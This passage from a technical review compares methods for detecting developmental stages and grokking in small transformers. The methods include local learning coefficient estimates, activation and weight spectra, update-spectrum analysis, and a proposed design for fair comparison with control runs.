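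For a single weight w with loss w², the weights with loss below ε span a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. For two weights a and b with loss (1 − ab)², λ is 1/2 instead of the usual 1 for two weights, because moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the loss. Scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor also leaves the loss unchanged, although it changes the spectra of both matrices.

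Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate λ by taking noisy gradient steps around the current weights, with a pull that keeps them close. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss at the visited points − loss at the current weights),

where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise. For the loss w², with no extra pull, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), so the formula returns 1/2. The method needs training data, several carefully tuned settings and a separate sampling run at every checkpoint, which is much more work than computing singular values for a small model.

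Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is rarely at one during training. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates when the pull was strong enough. But stable estimates can be wrong, and the true values for transformers are unknown.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues followed λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They smoothed the curve, plotted it against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage and common longer sequences in the second. Heads that attend to the previous token developed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The model converged in the fifth.

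They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. It first learned to give the best answer possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kinds of examples in its training data. Statistics of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, did not show clear boundaries between these stages.

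The estimate separates previous-token heads from induction heads, which is impressive because it uses no information about either. But the interpretation came from other tests designed for these models. The curve of λ rises in some stages and falls in others, and neither direction corresponds to a particular structure. The number of stages also depends on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it has to be to mark a boundary. A one-layer model would be a useful control, because ordinary induction heads cannot form in it. If a boundary appeared there at the same time as the supposed induction stage, that boundary could not be specific to induction.

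*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimates λ for one head at a time by holding all other weights fixed. In the same kind of two-layer model, the heads' λ curves were similar at first and then diverged. An automatic grouping of the curves matched a classification of the heads by what they do, with separate groups for induction heads and for heads that predict common token sequences. Among the second-layer heads, those that had memorised more sequences ended with a higher λ than those with simple rules.

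Wang and colleagues also estimated λ on one kind of text at a time. Two induction heads had nearly the same value on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the model's predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters than those that depended on the other head. This is better support for the measure than the match in timing, because the measure led to a new prediction that another method could test. They still trust only the order of the estimates, not their exact values.

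### The spectrum of activations

Researchers can also run a fixed sample of text through each checkpoint and compute the spectrum of the activations. This requires no knowledge of a circuit and only modest computation. Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found three phases in language-model pretraining, in which the effective rank of the activations first collapsed, then expanded two- to threefold, and finally contracted.

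In the transformer that Yunis and colleagues trained, by contrast, the effective rank of nearly every weight matrix declined. Both findings can be true of the same network. For example, a matrix might receive inputs that vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, and training might cause it to scale down the stronger direction.

| | Singular values of the matrix | Effective rank of the matrix | Spread of its outputs | Effective rank of its outputs |
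|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1 | 2 | 10, 1 | 1.36 |
| After | 0.1, 1 | 1.36 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The rank of the weights falls and the rank of the activations rises, although only one number has changed. In a real transformer, the activations also depend on all earlier layers and on the sample of text.

Sample size also affects the singular values of activations. If 512 activation vectors of 128 dimensions come from a distribution that is equally wide in every direction, their largest singular value will still be about three times their smallest, according to the Marchenko-Pastur law. The number of examples should therefore be the same at every checkpoint.

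A fall in activation rank does not show what the network learned. In Truong and colleagues' transformers, the entropy of the activations fell as they became more aligned with Fourier frequencies, with an average correlation of −0.82 before grokking. The MLP's entropy also collapsed, but it did not grok, and its Fourier alignment was only about 0.05 at the end of training. Entropy alone would have wrongly suggested that the MLP was grokking, and the error was visible only with a circuit-specific measure such as Fourier alignment.

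*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) measures the shape of the representations as well as their dimension. In a transformer that learned addition modulo 197, the local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions nearby points spread in, rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and fell to about 5 at grokking. Intrinsic dimension can be lower than rank. Points on a closed curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but if the curve combines five frequencies, it spans ten directions. The paper also uses persistent homology, which detects loops in a cloud of points. Truong reports that the loop became clear about 1,000 steps after test accuracy rose, so it would confirm grokking rather than predict it.

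### The spectrum of recent updates

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) analyses changes in the weights rather than the weights themselves. Xu lists the changes in all the network's weights at each training step, stacks the lists from the last 10 to 30 steps into a matrix, and computes its singular values. If the weights change in the same direction at every step, only one singular value is above zero. Xu's earlier measure for the bracket and command tasks covered the path from the start of training, not just the most recent steps.

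The difference between the update spectrum and a weight spectrum is easiest to see when weight decay acts alone. All the updates are then parallel, so the update matrix has rank one, while every weight matrix keeps its effective rank. The singular values of ten updates take little computation because they follow from a 10 by 10 table of the updates' dot products. Memory is the larger demand, since ten updates for a model with 124 million parameters take up about 5 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

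Xu finds the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values and counts the singular values above that gap. A language model with 51 million parameters had two dominant directions when trained with AdamW and one when trained with Muon. Xu reports that changes in the gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, but in only one of 24 runs without it.

The second figure may not reflect a low rate of false alarms, because weight decay affects the updates directly. In AdamW, it adds a pull towards zero that barely changes direction over ten steps. Once the network has memorised its data and the gradients are small, this pull can dominate the updates. Runs without decay lack it whether or not they are about to generalise. Runs with full weight decay that never grok would be a better control.

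The optimiser's momentum can also produce a gap between singular values. AdamW averages recent gradients, so neighbouring updates overlap. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, and ignoring AdamW's separate scaling of each weight, even completely random gradients would make the largest singular value of ten consecutive updates more than twice the second. Xu argues that noise is negligible because every observed singular value is 9 to 300 times a theoretical detection threshold. But that threshold applies to the strength of the signal alone, and the observed values include noise. In a model with 160 million parameters, ten updates of independent noise would exceed the threshold about 65-fold.

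### A fair comparison

Dates from different papers are hard to compare because the tasks, models and thresholds differ. Truong makes this point about the loop in the representations, which lagged test accuracy by about 1,000 steps, and the fall in embedding rank, which lagged it by about 20,000. The lags might differ because these are separate events, or only because the two studies defined lag differently.

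A fair comparison would apply every measure to the same closely spaced checkpoints from the same runs. The measures need different records and prior knowledge.

| Measure | Needed at each checkpoint | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Weight spectrum | Weights | A random baseline |
| Prefix-matching score | Attention on repeated random tokens | What the head should do |
| Query-key trace | Weights and some attention patterns | How the head does it |
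| Fourier synchronisation | Activations on all inputs | The right order of the answers |
| Local learning coefficient | Many noisy steps on training data | Tuned sampling settings |
| Activation spectrum | Activations on a fixed sample | A suitable sample |
| Update spectrum | The last 10 to 30 updates | The optimiser's own effect |

Some of the runs must never form the structure. For grokking, these could be networks trained on shuffled answers and seeds that memorise under full weight decay without generalising. For induction heads, they could be one-layer models, though these also differ from two-layer models in other ways. Researchers would set each measure's threshold on one group of runs, then count hits and false alarms on another. They would need many control runs, because a measure that gave no false alarms in seven could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 35 per cent, at the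 95 per cent confidence level. With no false alarms in 24, the limit would still be 12 per cent.

Each measure should also predict better than simple alternatives, such as the time of memorisation or a bend in the loss curve. A measure that changes long before the structure forms is of little use if the gap varies too much to narrow down when the structure will form.

None of these studies does all of this. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* compares homology, intrinsic dimension and Fourier measures on one task. Mehendale and Chopra count false alarms for several measures, but do not include the local learning coefficient or the update spectrum. Truong describes another 2026 study, by a different Wang and colleagues, that separates runs that grok from runs that do not and weighs false alarms against lead time. Its measures include effective rank, but Truong's description mentions neither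 circuit tests nor the local learning coefficient.
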